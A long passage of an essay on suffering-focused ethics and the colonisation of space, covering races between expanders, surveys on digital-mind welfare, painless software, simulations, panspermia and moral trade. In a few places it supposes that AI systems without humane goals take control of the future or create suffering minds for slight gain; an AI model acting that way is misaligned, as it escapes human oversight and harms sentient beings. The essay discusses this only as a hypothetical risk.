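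Expansion always risks causing suffering, for instance through wars with other colonisers or in the software that helps run the expansion. Suppose a group expanding at full speed would cause *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value it creates. The humane group counts this suffering against the value created, and Buhler calls the ratio *x*/10 its "disvalue penalty". The positive utilitarians ignore the suffering, so their penalty is zero.

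The humane group therefore has reason to slow down, take precautions and ask whether colonising is worthwhile at all, while its rivals go ahead. Over a long race, the rivals end up with more territory. Buhler thinks the same can happen within a single civilisation, as the people in charge of the expansion gradually push out colleagues who slow it down. A group that cared even more about suffering would have a larger penalty and do worse still. If Buhler is right, the race raises *d* and lowers *p*.

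Humane colonists could try to expand at full speed and act on their values later. Carl Shulman argued along these lines in 2012, comparing colonists who want to create rich, happy lives with "Locusts" who want only to spread. A self-copying probe must already carry an enormous amount of technical and astronomical data, so an instruction to build happy societies later would add almost nothing. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Over an unlimited distance, even that slowdown would eventually put the Locusts decisively ahead, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Error-correcting codes could also protect the instruction from changing on the way.

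Buhler finds much of this persuasive for colonists who only want to add good things, but thinks that preventing suffering often can't wait. If the expansion itself relies on software that suffers, the harm happens before the colonists act on their humane values. Colonists also have to prepare for conflicts before they meet their rivals. Humane groups have more to lose if their values drift or a malevolent person takes over their technology, so they would want to devote more resources to guarding against both. At present, people who worry about suffering also tend to doubt that colonising space is a good idea.

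The strength of this reply depends on how much of the suffering would occur during the expansion. Shulman expects it to be a small part of the total, because probes need most of their mass for things like fuel, propulsion and shielding, which leaves little room for computation. If most minds come into existence after settlement, most of the work of protecting them can also wait until then. Delaying the launch is a more serious handicap than extra instructions, because a group that deliberates for a century before sending its first probe will reach every contested star a century later than it could have.

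Humane people could also join the expanders and argue for caution. Buhler expects the expanders to sideline anyone who pushes hard for caution, since it slows the project down. Some commenters on his post doubted that selection would be so strong. One noted that biological and cultural evolution have produced very diverse results even under strong pressure, and was reluctant to treat any single factor as decisive without evidence of how large its effect is. Another replied that almost every species is still selfish, and that a single trait is easier to predict than a whole way of life.

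Selection has also had a long time to work, and people still care about suffering. Buhler answers that people in rich countries live in an unusual period when they can survive with almost any values, and that this probably won't last. Selection may also favor concern for suffering. A commenter quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks that only open societies that correct their own errors can keep producing knowledge. Such societies might make moral progress as well.

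Buhler says he is deeply uncertain how strong the effect is, and it occurs only if there is a race. Governments that could stop unlicensed launches would remove much of the pressure, though parties that cannot agree on a division may also fail to agree on such controls.

### Why avoiding suffering might be cheap

The optimistic case starts from the fact that few people want others to suffer. Shoppers buy factory-farmed meat because it is cheap and they like the taste, and hardly anyone would pay extra to make the animals suffer. If advanced technology can supply the same goods without suffering for slightly more, even owners who care only a little should choose the painless version. For example, an owner with resources worth 1,000 who would give up 2 to prevent the suffering in his region will prevent it if doing so costs 1. An owner who doesn't care at all won't spend even that, so low costs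 help only if owners have some concern about suffering. Gloor likewise expects that a superintelligent AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values would create suffering minds for the slightest gain.

Shulman expects existing trends against cruelty to continue. He mentions lab-grown meat and "perfect actor" programs, which could enjoy playing characters in pain for other people's entertainment. He also expects people to pay to address moral concerns, much as they buy carbon offsets, and thinks a passionate minority could create enough bliss to outweigh a much larger number of unpleasant simulations. A suffering minimiser would welcome the actor programs, but the offsets would be worth nothing on an absolute or lexical view.

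Concern might also widen as people reflect. Many societies that once took slavery for granted now condemn it. Future people could also have AI systems to help them reason, or technology that lets them experience life as another creature. But factory farming has grown as societies have become richer, which is evidence against relying on this. People may come to sympathize with a new group without changing what they buy.

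For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about how the future might go for digital minds, which are computer systems capable of experience. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind appears by 2040 and to rate the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after that mind appears, from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 who answered gave a median rating of 5 and a mean of 4.4, and 20 percent expected a negative result. Reasons for optimism included deliberate design for happiness and the possibility that happier minds would be more productive. Reasons for pessimism included painful training, a lack of legal protection, and developers who care only about usefulness.

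A net welfare rating is less informative for a suffering minimiser than for a classical utilitarian. Net welfare could be strongly positive in Gloor's example of an s-risk, which has 99 happy minds for each miserable one. The forecast also covers only the first decade. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think the subject is important.

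The same experts expected the public to be divided. Their median forecast was that, ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm, and 30 percent would want them to have civil rights such as self-ownership. Most thought the typical citizen would underestimate how much digital minds could benefit or suffer. Respondents suggested that AI welfare might be a "luxury good", which people will more readily pay for as they grow richer. They also pointed out that many people condemn factory farms but keep buying their products.

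Many Americans already express concern for AI systems that might be sentient. In 2021 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed 1,232 US adults. About 75 percent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48 percent agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that moral concern for AI welfare rose significantly from 2021 to 2023.

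A later wave of the survey, from the end of 2024, covered a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66 percent of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021. The figure was only 57 percent among 1,510 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, so the result depends on the sample. A ban would prevent AI systems from suffering, but people may support it mainly because they fear AI, and the surveys have found a lot of fear.

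*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. Both groups thought it more likely than not that AI systems would have subjective experience by the end of the century, and both supported developers adopting safeguards now. None of these surveys required respondents to give up anything for the protections they favoured. That may not matter much if protections turn out to require almost no resources, but if they take up a tenth of an owner's resources, the answers are weak evidence of what owners would do.

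### How much power suffering-focused people would have

Many people give suffering some extra weight, but far fewer seem to hold a strong suffering-focused view. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one set, participants said a world needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be positive overall. In another, they thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so most seem to reject Narveson's idea that creating happy people is neutral.

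The wording of the question may explain some of the extra weight on suffering. A respondent might consider a world positive if at least 60 percent of its people are happy, negative if at least 60 percent are unhappy, and neither in between. If researchers ask only when the world becomes positive, the respondent will answer 60 percent and seem to weigh suffering more heavily than happiness. If they also ask when it becomes negative, they will learn that the respondent weighs the two equally.

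People give more extreme answers when they have to bring about the suffering themselves. In a pilot for the same research, 172 people imagined a button that would create a world containing 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median respondent would push it only if there were at least 1,000 happy people, or 100 for each person who suffers.

Caviola and colleagues also describe an older pilot by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, with only 14 participants. Participants were asked whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused. When asked how much pleasure would be enough, the lowest answer anyone gave was 800 minutes. In a second version, several people would each get one minute of pleasure, and all but one participant said that no number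 of people would be enough. This answer resembles a lexical view, but someone can refuse to hurt a stranger without thinking that the resulting world would be worse.

A study by the economist Spears comes closer to counting the people who hold the Asymmetry. He described a couple deciding whether to have another child and asked whether it mattered to their decision that the child's life would be full of suffering, or full of happiness. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought that both facts mattered, and 15 percent thought that only the suffering did. The 15 percent is a rough guide at best, because a person can hold that view about having children without wanting to spend a galaxy's resources on preventing suffering elsewhere, and some of the 75 percent may think that suffering matters much more than happiness.

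How many people count as suffering-focused also depends on how strong the view has to be. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the public's average view is already strong enough to prioritize preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. Gloor's threshold is higher. Given how good he thinks the future could be, he estimates that a view is downside-focused in practice only if it makes reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or even 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. The median answer in the 172-person pilot reaches 100, but the question was about people who "generally" suffer or are happy, not the extremes Gloor has in mind.

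Control of the future may depend on wealth, armies or advanced AI. Surveys give every respondent equal weight, so even an exact count of suffering-focused people would not show how much of the universe they could win. If property from before artificial general intelligence turned into permanent claims on galaxies, the values of a few thousand very rich people could matter more than those of everyone else. The small fundraising targets of suffering-focused groups suggest that they currently have little money.

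Values may also change before anyone divides the cosmic future. Participants in a study by Caviola and colleagues shifted towards judging populations by total welfare when prompted to reflect. Gloor has the impression that more people come to favour creating a good future, or at least avoiding extinction, after working through the arguments in population ethics. If Buhler is right, the people who join the race for space will care less about suffering than the public does today.

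### Low, middle and high estimates

The three cases below start from Bostrom's 10<sup>48</sup> years of experience. The low case uses Tomasik's 10<sup>−5</sup> for the proportion of experience that is negative, and it assumes, generously, that Spears's 15 percent of people would hold 15 percent of resources. The middle case uses the 1 percent from Gloor's example, which he did not offer as a forecast. The high case assumes that indifferent owners produce as much suffering as happiness. The resource shares in the middle and high cases are guesses.

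| Case | What other owners are like | Negative share of experience | Suffering-focused share of resources | Years of suffering without a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Most care a little, and prevention is nearly free | 0.001% | 15% | 8.5 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Middle | Most treat their own kind well but neglect some other minds | 1% | 1% | 9.9 × 10<sup>45</sup> |
| High | Most are indifferent, because of the race or because AI systems without humane goals took control | 50% | 0.1% | 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> |

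The high figure is almost 60,000 times the low one, and nearly all of the difference comes from *d*. Cutting the party's share from 15 percent to 0.1 percent adds only about 18 percent to the suffering. So the most important assumption is whether the people or systems in control care at all about the minds that might suffer. If they do, the next most important is how much they would have to give up to act on that concern.

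The party's share matters more when deciding which terms to accept, because a pure suffering minimiser should give up its territory in exchange for any percentage reduction in suffering larger than its share.

For a weak negative utilitarian, *d* matters too. Suppose it gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness and would fill its own region with happy lives. In the high case it should give up the region for any reduction above 0.12 percent, and in the middle case for any above 11 percent. In the low case it should keep the region whatever the others offer, because they would cause so little suffering that ending all of it would be worth less than the happy lives the utilitarian could create.

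## Demands about digital minds and animals in other regions

A party that wants welfare terms must specify what the other owners should stop doing. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, describes three main ways settling space could multiply suffering. People could spread wild animals to other planets, run simulations that contain sentient beings, or rely on software that suffers while it works. He puts the chance that human colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 percent, leaving aside any compromise with people like him.

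Little of this suffering depends on a region's owner being cruel, or even human. Tomasik expects that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still experiment on sentient creatures and need many possibly sentient robots to run its mines and factories. Farming and deliberate cruelty are further sources of suffering.

### Painful software and painful training

A suffering subroutine is a process inside a larger computation that itself suffers. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, trying out actions and adjusting their behaviour according to a score. Tomasik worries that some such programs will resemble the pain systems in animal brains closely enough to suffer, and that owners will run them on a huge scale because they work well. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) gives a commercial reason to expect this. Pain motivates a learner in many situations, and the learner can't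 switch it off. If it also makes AI systems learn faster, companies will profit from building it in.

The obvious demand is that owners use other algorithms. In his essay on compromise, Tomasik compares suffering subroutines to pollution, and imagines negative utilitarians paying the other parties to switch to painless algorithms that are "slightly costlier". How much costlier depends on what makes a system suffer. Metzinger, a philosopher of mind, lists four necessary conditions:

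- The system is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences its states as its own.
- Some of those states have negative valence, meaning that the system wants them to end.
- The states are "transparent", meaning that the system experiences them as simply real and cannot step back and see them as products of its own processing.

Reliably blocking any one of these prevents suffering but may make the system less useful. Metzinger cites Agarwal and Edelman, who think a system without transparency might keep the practical benefits of pain but would need more computation. He suspects that this extra computation is why evolution rarely produced such minds. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) also raises doubts about whether a mechanism could regulate a system's behaviour as pain does without making the system suffer.

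Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give some grounds for optimism in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose all its future offspring within moments in a fire, but can't gain nearly as much from any single meal. Designers of new minds don't have to copy that imbalance, and they can probably avoid it more easily than surgeons could remove it from a human brain.

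No one knows how many more resources painless algorithms would need, but an invented example shows how the difference might matter. Suppose painful algorithms do half of an owner's computing, and painless ones need 2 percent more resources for the same work. If computing uses all the region's resources, a complete ban on painful algorithms is equivalent to losing about 1 percent of those resources. For an owner with a billion galaxies, that is about 10 million galaxies.

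Exceptions could greatly reduce the cost of meeting the demand. In one of Tomasik's examples, a robotics company trains its robots with an algorithm that is extremely effective but painful, and robot welfarists campaign for a law against it. The two sides eventually agree that the company may use the algorithm only where it shows an ethics committee a clear need. Suppose that 5 percent of uses account for 60 percent of the extra cost, because painless algorithms do those jobs badly. If the committee exempts only those uses, the owner's cost falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. If all uses are equally painful, this still prevents 95 percent of the suffering.

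A party that adds up suffering should usually accept this exemption and use the bargaining power it keeps to negotiate better terms elsewhere. A party with a lexical-threshold view would first need to know how bad the exempted training is, because the jobs that require pain may also involve the worst pain. In either case, the committee needs members whom the owner didn't choose.

Owners who are racing rivals would resist most, because a 1 percent handicap could make them lose territory. A rule that binds everyone at once removes much of that worry. The party can also leave some demands out. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete digital workers often and replace them with newer versions. Many people would want to forbid this, but a pure suffering minimiser has no objection to a painless deletion that the worker doesn't dread.

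### Simulations with sentient beings in them

Tomasik suggests that a superintelligence could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to estimate what aliens are like, or simulate wars in detail to plan for real ones. Tomasik (2014) also discusses simulations run for leisure in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*. People might visit a virtual ancient Earth whose animals have lifelike digital brains, or play games in which the monsters are as sentient as real animals. Even a virtual living room might contain an insect caught in a spider's web.

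He proposes skipping the computations that produce the suffering. For entertainment this should require little sacrifice, because a player sees only how the monster behaves. A program that makes it roar and limp without simulating a detailed brain may even need less computing. The main resistance would come from people who care whether the creature is real.

Suffering is harder to leave out of a simulation that has to be accurate. A biologist who wants to know how pain evolved can't find out by simulating animals that don't feel it, and a general who simulates soldiers without fear may get the battle wrong. The party could propose the same arrangement as for the robots, with coarse models as the default and a committee to approve detailed ones. It could also ask researchers to share results, so that owners don't each run the same painful experiment. Scientists and military planners would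 still have to give something up, and planners who expect a war would be especially reluctant.

### Wild animals in new worlds

Terraforming, which means making a planet habitable for life from Earth, would create new populations of wild animals. Most sentient animals in the wild die young, often from hunger, disease or predators. An owner who doesn't care about nature has little reason to terraform, because digital minds don't need breathable air. Tomasik notes that terraforming would probably take thousands of years, while he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most.

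A ban on new wild ecosystems would therefore mainly affect people who love nature. The party could soften the ban with a bargain like the one Tomasik suggests for deep ecologists, which keeps the animals they value most and replaces some others with lifelike robots. Designers could switch off the robots' capacity to suffer at moments such as when they are eaten.

Tomasik admits that the robots would probably have to suffer to some degree to function. But without predators or competition for food, they could manage with simpler minds, and engineers might find more humane algorithms than those that evolved. He also admits that some people would reject the robots. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods, even if he never saw them, and that "robot beasties" would satisfy him less.

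Under this bargain, people who value the natural process itself would lose far more than people who want to look at elk, who would lose almost nothing. Tomasik quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respecting nature includes respecting "painful killings for the purpose of life support". On that view, a forest without predation has lost part of its value.

Nature lovers may also fear that the next demand will be to destroy existing wildlife. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unpublished manuscript, argues that opposing new ecosystems doesn't commit anyone to this. Someone can condemn people for conceiving a child they plan to abandon and still not want to kill orphans. A party could reassure the ecologists by limiting its demands to new worlds, though for a strict negative utilitarian this would be a concession.

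### Microbes sent to start life elsewhere

Directed panspermia is the deliberate seeding of lifeless planets with microbes. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects it to become affordable very soon, even for small nations or rich individuals, because the cargo is microscopic. He warns that it might turn a peaceful dead planet into a "suffering machine", since over billions of years the microbes could evolve into animals that feel pain and fear.

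*The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula 2022) explains why evolved life might contain more suffering than happiness. A trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000, and only a handful of the young reach adulthood. Many die before they can feel anything, but many of the rest starve or are eaten. Sivula treats the overall balance as an open question, and nobody knows whether evolution elsewhere would follow the same course. A suffering minimiser needs only the weaker claim that evolved life would contain a lot of suffering.

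The demand here is not to send the probes. An indifferent owner loses nothing by complying and saves the cost of the mission. A biocentrist, who thinks that life is valuable in itself, may have to give up what they see as the most important project of all. Sivula sets out the argument for sending the probes, which is that Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars will shine for trillions, and that humanity might destroy itself before it has preserved life elsewhere. The chemist Michael Mautner goes further and wants to maximise the total mass of living things over time, measured in kilogram-years.

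A bargain may be possible even with Mautner. On his measure, a kilogram of algae counts for as much as a kilogram of gazelle, so tanks of algae that never evolve into animals could provide much of what he values. But Mautner also says that we may want to maximise conscious life, which the algae would not add to. Sivula describes weaker forms of biocentrism that value only complex or sentient life, and their supporters would want the evolution that the suffering-focused side fears.

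Both sides might agree to wait. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium until people can predict the long-term results. Sandberg explains that one of them leans towards biocentrism and the other towards judging life by how it feels. Sivula also advises holding off until further research. A biocentrist would lose very little by waiting a century if life will then last for billions of years, unless humanity dies out in the meantime. A permanent ban would be a much larger concession. Either a temporary or a permanent ban would require each owner to police its own inhabitants, since one rich enthusiast could launch a probe that nobody can recall.

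### Farmed animals

Settlers who want to eat what people eat now might take animal farming with them. *The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book that opposes starting irreversible colonisation until safeguards exist, lists the spread of factory farming among the dangers. People with suffering-focused values could demand that settlers replace farmed animals with plants or with meat grown from cells. Settlers would lose only whatever advantage in price and taste farmed meat still had, which should be small for a civilisation that can build starships.

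Some diners would still insist on meat from an animal, and some farmers would want to keep their way of life. Others would resist for moral reasons. In his 2018 essay *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding observes that many classical utilitarians think it permissible, even good, to breed animals for food if their lives are "net positive", and that some think most lives on factory farms might qualify. So a term that required farmed animals to have good lives overall could change very little. The party would have to specify the treatment it wants to rule out, such as painful slaughter.

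### Deliberate cruelty and punishment

Malice, revenge and the wish to rule by fear could lead an owner to create suffering on purpose. Advanced technology could make that suffering worse than anything in history. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds might be capable of misery completely outside human experience.

They also think a policy that almost everyone could accept should include preventing such lives, even if humans have to give something up, because humanity can thrive without those lives. A ban on deliberate cruelty takes nothing from owners who don't want to be cruel. Sadists would resist it, as would people who believe some wrongdoers deserve torment, and rulers who want to keep torture available as a threat. Those who want wrongdoers to suffer might settle for confinement without pain, but sadists have no such substitute.

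The party could also ask owners not to build minds capable of extreme agony. This would protect the minds from accidents and thieves as well as from the owner. But it conflicts with some of the research needed for painless software. Metzinger reports a warning from Vinding that a better understanding of the physical signs of suffering would also help malevolent people create suffering more effectively. An agreement might have to restrict who can see the research results.

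### Which demands to put first

The table ranks the demands by how much suffering each would prevent relative to how much an indifferent owner would give up to meet it. Nobody has measured these sacrifices, so the order is a judgement.

| Demand | Cost to an indifferent owner | Who would lose something they value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No deliberate cruelty | Almost none | Sadists, believers in harsh retribution |
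| 2. No seeding of planets | None, and it saves the cost of probes | Biocentrists |
| 3. No new wild ecosystems | Almost none | Deep ecologists |
| 4. No suffering in games and nature simulations | Little | People who want the creatures to be real |
| 5. Painless software, with exceptions | Perhaps a fraction of a percent of resources | Owners racing against rivals |
| 6. No farming that makes animals suffer | Slightly dearer or less familiar food | Some farmers and diners |
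| 7. No suffering in research and planning simulations | Lost knowledge and poorer planning | Scientists, military planners |

The first three demands require so little of an indifferent owner that the ratio can't be used to rank them, so they are ordered by how bad the suffering might be. Painless software ranks above farming because digital minds need few resources to run. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. If the humane alternative increases resource use by the same percentage in both cases, and the minds suffer equally, each extra unit of resources prevents far more suffering among digital minds than among farmed animals.

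The highest-ranked demands wouldn't necessarily prevent the most suffering. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and Tomasik points out that a civilisation that captured much more of a star's energy could run vastly more minds than any biosphere holds. Unless suffering is extremely rare in those computations, most suffering will be digital. A party that obtained only the first three demands might ban all places built to cause suffering and all wild ecosystems, yet leave most of the suffering in place. It should quickly accept the terms that are easy to obtain and save most of its bargaining power for demands about software.

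Different owners would also rank the demands differently. A deep ecologist would readily accept a requirement that software be painless, because it doesn't affect forests, but would rank the ban on new ecosystems last. A biocentrist would rank the ban on seeding last. The party would therefore do better to offer each owner a different package than to insist on one list. For example, it can let deep ecologists have a few living planets if they run all their computers humanely.

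### Disagreement over which systems can suffer

The terms about software and simulations need a way to identify the systems they cover. Suppose an owner runs a trillion copies of a program that schedules deliveries. The suffering-focused party thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the program suffers, and the owner thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000.

A fixed list would name the protected kinds of system. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 does this for animals, covering vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs, and ministers can add other invertebrates. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) cites the act as an example of precaution turned into enforceable policy. A list is easy to apply, but if the scheduling program isn't on it, the owner can do as it likes with the program. Engineers could also redesign a listed program just enough that it no longer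 fits the description. Tomasik thinks the worst future suffering may well come from something totally unexpected. No list written in advance would include that, so somebody would need the power to amend the list.

A probability threshold would cover unfamiliar systems too. According to *When Should We Protect AI?*, the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long hold that a chance of about 1 in 1,000 is enough to warrant moral consideration when the potential harm is severe. In the example, the party's estimate puts the program above this threshold and the owner's puts it below, so they still disagree. McClelland (2026) argues in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that better science won't soon settle such disputes, because nobody knows which signs of consciousness to look for in a machine or how much weight to give them.

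Surveys don't help much in judging a particular program. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a median estimate among specialists of a 20 percent chance that digital minds will exist by 2030. It also cites median estimates of 25 to 30 percent, among AI researchers and the public, that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2034. These figures are far above 1 in 1,000, but they are about whether any such system will exist, not whether delivery software is one.

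A threshold also doesn't account for the number of copies. Even on the owner's estimate, a trillion copies with a 1 in 100,000 chance of suffering contain an expected 10 million sufferers, though probably either all of the copies suffer or none do. A party that goes by expected suffering would prefer protections that increase gradually with both the probability of suffering and the number of copies. Counting subjects may also be difficult, because one system might contain more than one, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes.

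The most cautious option is to ban any system that might be conscious. Metzinger proposes a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk of an "explosion of negative phenomenology", because there is no good theory of consciousness or of suffering in machines. He considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size. Researchers would study the problem during the moratorium, which could be ended early, refined or extended beyond 2050 depending on what they learned. He concedes that this research might itself produce the first artificial suffering.

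*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls his argument unsound and says it rests on a category error. McClelland makes the more practical objection that a ban on systems whose consciousness is uncertain requires agreement about which cases are uncertain, and people don't agree about that. Some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, while others consider it an open question. The owner in the example could claim to be certain that the scheduling program feels nothing.

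McClelland suggests asking about valence instead, meaning whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can answer no without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, if the scheduling program has no states that work like pain or pleasure, it can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious. He proposes that people avoid building AI that has such states, and accepts that this could mean giving up a lot if advanced AI turns out to need them.

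Researchers have begun to look for valence in current AI systems. McClelland mentions a study that found "functional emotions" in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and others in which models weighed points against stipulated pains or chose to leave certain conversations. He cautions that a model may be playing a role or repeating patterns from its training data. But he expects ordinary research to reduce this uncertainty, though not the uncertainty about consciousness.

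His ban is broader than a suffering minimiser needs, because it would also rule out minds that feel only pleasure. A total utilitarian who wants to fill galaxies with bliss could never accept it. A ban on negative valence alone would let the utilitarian go ahead if engineers can build minds that feel pleasure without pain. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have intense, lasting pleasures without the painful parts of human life.

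The parties to a bargain also don't have to agree about consciousness. If the suffering-focused party pays the owner to replace the scheduling program, the owner loses only the difference in efficiency, whether or not the program could suffer. An owner who is sure that it feels nothing has no moral reason to keep it. The contract can specify software features that both sides can check, without mentioning suffering. The suffering-focused party might pay for some replacements that prevent no suffering, and the contract would still need a procedure for new designs.

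Some people would want the terms to protect more systems. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could have moral standing even if they never have experiences. A suffering minimiser has no reason to use bargaining power to protect systems without experiences, and might have to oppose an ally who wanted to.

### Why wider concern can backfire

The party may still need most of this detail even if it persuades other owners to care about all sentient beings. Anthis (2021) argues in *Moral Circle Expansion* that widening humanity's moral concern in this way should be a priority for anyone who wants to improve the far future. Vinding agrees that it is probably beneficial but warns that it could also increase suffering. People who care about wild animals usually want to preserve their habitats, with the hunger and predation in them. People who care about digital minds may want to create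 as many happy ones as possible, and some of those could turn out miserable.

He shows how much suffering even a demanding standard can permit. Suppose people accept one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness, and settle space with 10<sup>30</sup> beings who each live for a hundred years. Their standard would allow more than 10<sup>28</sup> years of the worst suffering. If they required 10<sup>15</sup> times as much happiness for each day of suffering, they would still allow more than 10 trillion years of it.

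Vinding therefore favours widening concern and deepening concern about suffering at the same time, and thinks promoting suffering-focused values is more reliable than widening concern alone. The same danger affects how a party should word its terms. Suppose an agreement allows one miserable digital mind per million, and an owner who has come to love digital minds creates a thousand times as many as planned. There would then be a thousand times as many miserable minds, even though the owner had kept to the agreement. A limit on the total number in the region would have prevented this.

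## Paying for the demands

Few owners will accept welfare terms just because a suffering-focused party asks. The party can pay them to accept, or find people who already dislike suffering a little and get them to share the cost.

### Trade between people who disagree

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. He agrees to give up meat if she gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for a change they think makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

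People can also trade when they want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If they both send the money to Oxfam instead, the two campaigns are as evenly matched as before, and a charity they both like has an extra $2,000. Rival factions could do the same with resources they would otherwise spend fighting over the future.

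A trade has to leave each side better off, by its own standards, than it would be with no deal. Sometimes no simple option does this. For example, two people might achieve more by working together on one project, yet each would rather work alone than join the other's. Ord suggests that they could toss a coin, or that one could join the other's project in return for a side payment, such as a donation to a charity of her choice. In his example, the side payment can leave both better off than the coin toss. Territory would make a convenient side payment because a party can hand over any amount, from one planet to a billion galaxies.

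Payments also work on people with no moral interest in the outcome. Victoria could pay a stranger to stop eating meat. Ord calls this a mixed moral trade, because Victoria gains morally and the stranger gains personally. A suffering-focused party would make the same kind of trade if it gave galaxies to an owner who just wanted more of them.

### How much each side gains

The deal between Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists was worth 60 to each side, compared with the 50 that each expected from fighting. He also works out a deal for a case in which the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning total control.

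Let *x* be the value of a deal to the welfarists and *y* its value to the ecologists, where total victory is worth 100 and total defeat 0. Tomasik represents the best available deals by the curve *y* = 100 − *x*²/100. Raising *x* from 0 to 10 lowers *y* by only 1, because the welfarists can start with the termites and cockroaches, which the ecologists would hardly miss. Raising *x* from 90 to 100 lowers *y* by 19, because only the animals the ecologists love most are left.

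Fighting is worth 20 to the welfarists and 80 to the ecologists. These two values add up to 100 whatever the odds, so the possible values of fighting form a straight line. The curve of possible deals lies above that line. For example, a deal worth 20 to the welfarists can be worth 96 to the ecologists, 16 more than they expect from fighting. Because of this gap, both sides can gain from a deal.

The mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over fighting. Here that product is

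(*x* − 20)(*y* − 80) = (*x* − 20)(20 − *x*²/100).

The product is largest where its derivative is zero, which gives 3*x*² − 40*x* − 2,000 = 0. The positive solution is *x* ≈ 33.3, so *y* ≈ 88.9. Tomasik calculates the product for every second value of *x* and rounds the answer to 34 and 88. If the welfarists' score measures the share of suffering removed, the deal removes a third of it, while fighting would remove a fifth on average.

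On the same curve, Nash's rule gives the two sides about 61 and 63 at even odds. If the welfarists had only a 2 percent chance of winning, they would get about 8.9, more than four times their expected return from fighting. Weak parties do well on this curve because the other side loses almost nothing by making the first concessions.

Real negotiators may not follow Nash's rule. At odds of 20 to 80, both sides do at least as well as they would by fighting under any deal on the curve that gives the welfarists between 20 and 44.7. The rule that equalises proportional gains would give the welfarists about 33.5, almost the same as Nash's rule, but if they bargained badly they might get barely more than 20.

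If the ecologists valued every wild animal equally, termites included, and the welfarists minded each one's suffering equally, removing a fifth of the animals would be worth 20 to the welfarists and leave the ecologists with 80. The best deals would lie on the same straight line as the results of fighting, so one side could gain only if the other lost. Like Tomasik's paperclip and staple makers, the two sides would gain nothing from a deal if they cared only about the average outcome. A suffering minimiser facing a sadist who values only suffering would be in the same position, because removing any suffering would be a real loss to the sadist.

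Tomasik accepts that such bargains favour the strong, even if that seems unfair. The animals have no bargaining power, so their interests count only as far as welfarists have the power to bargain for them.

### Paying in territory

Tomasik compares painful software to pollution. He suggests that negative utilitarians could offer others stars and planets in exchange for not running it. These would be stars and planets that the negative utilitarians would otherwise have owned or had some chance of winning.

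Similar deals already exist on Earth, where outsiders pay countries to limit what happens within their own borders. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* describes one from 1987, in which the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount and Bolivia established protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 such swaps have followed. Norway and other rich countries also pay Brazil to reduce deforestation.

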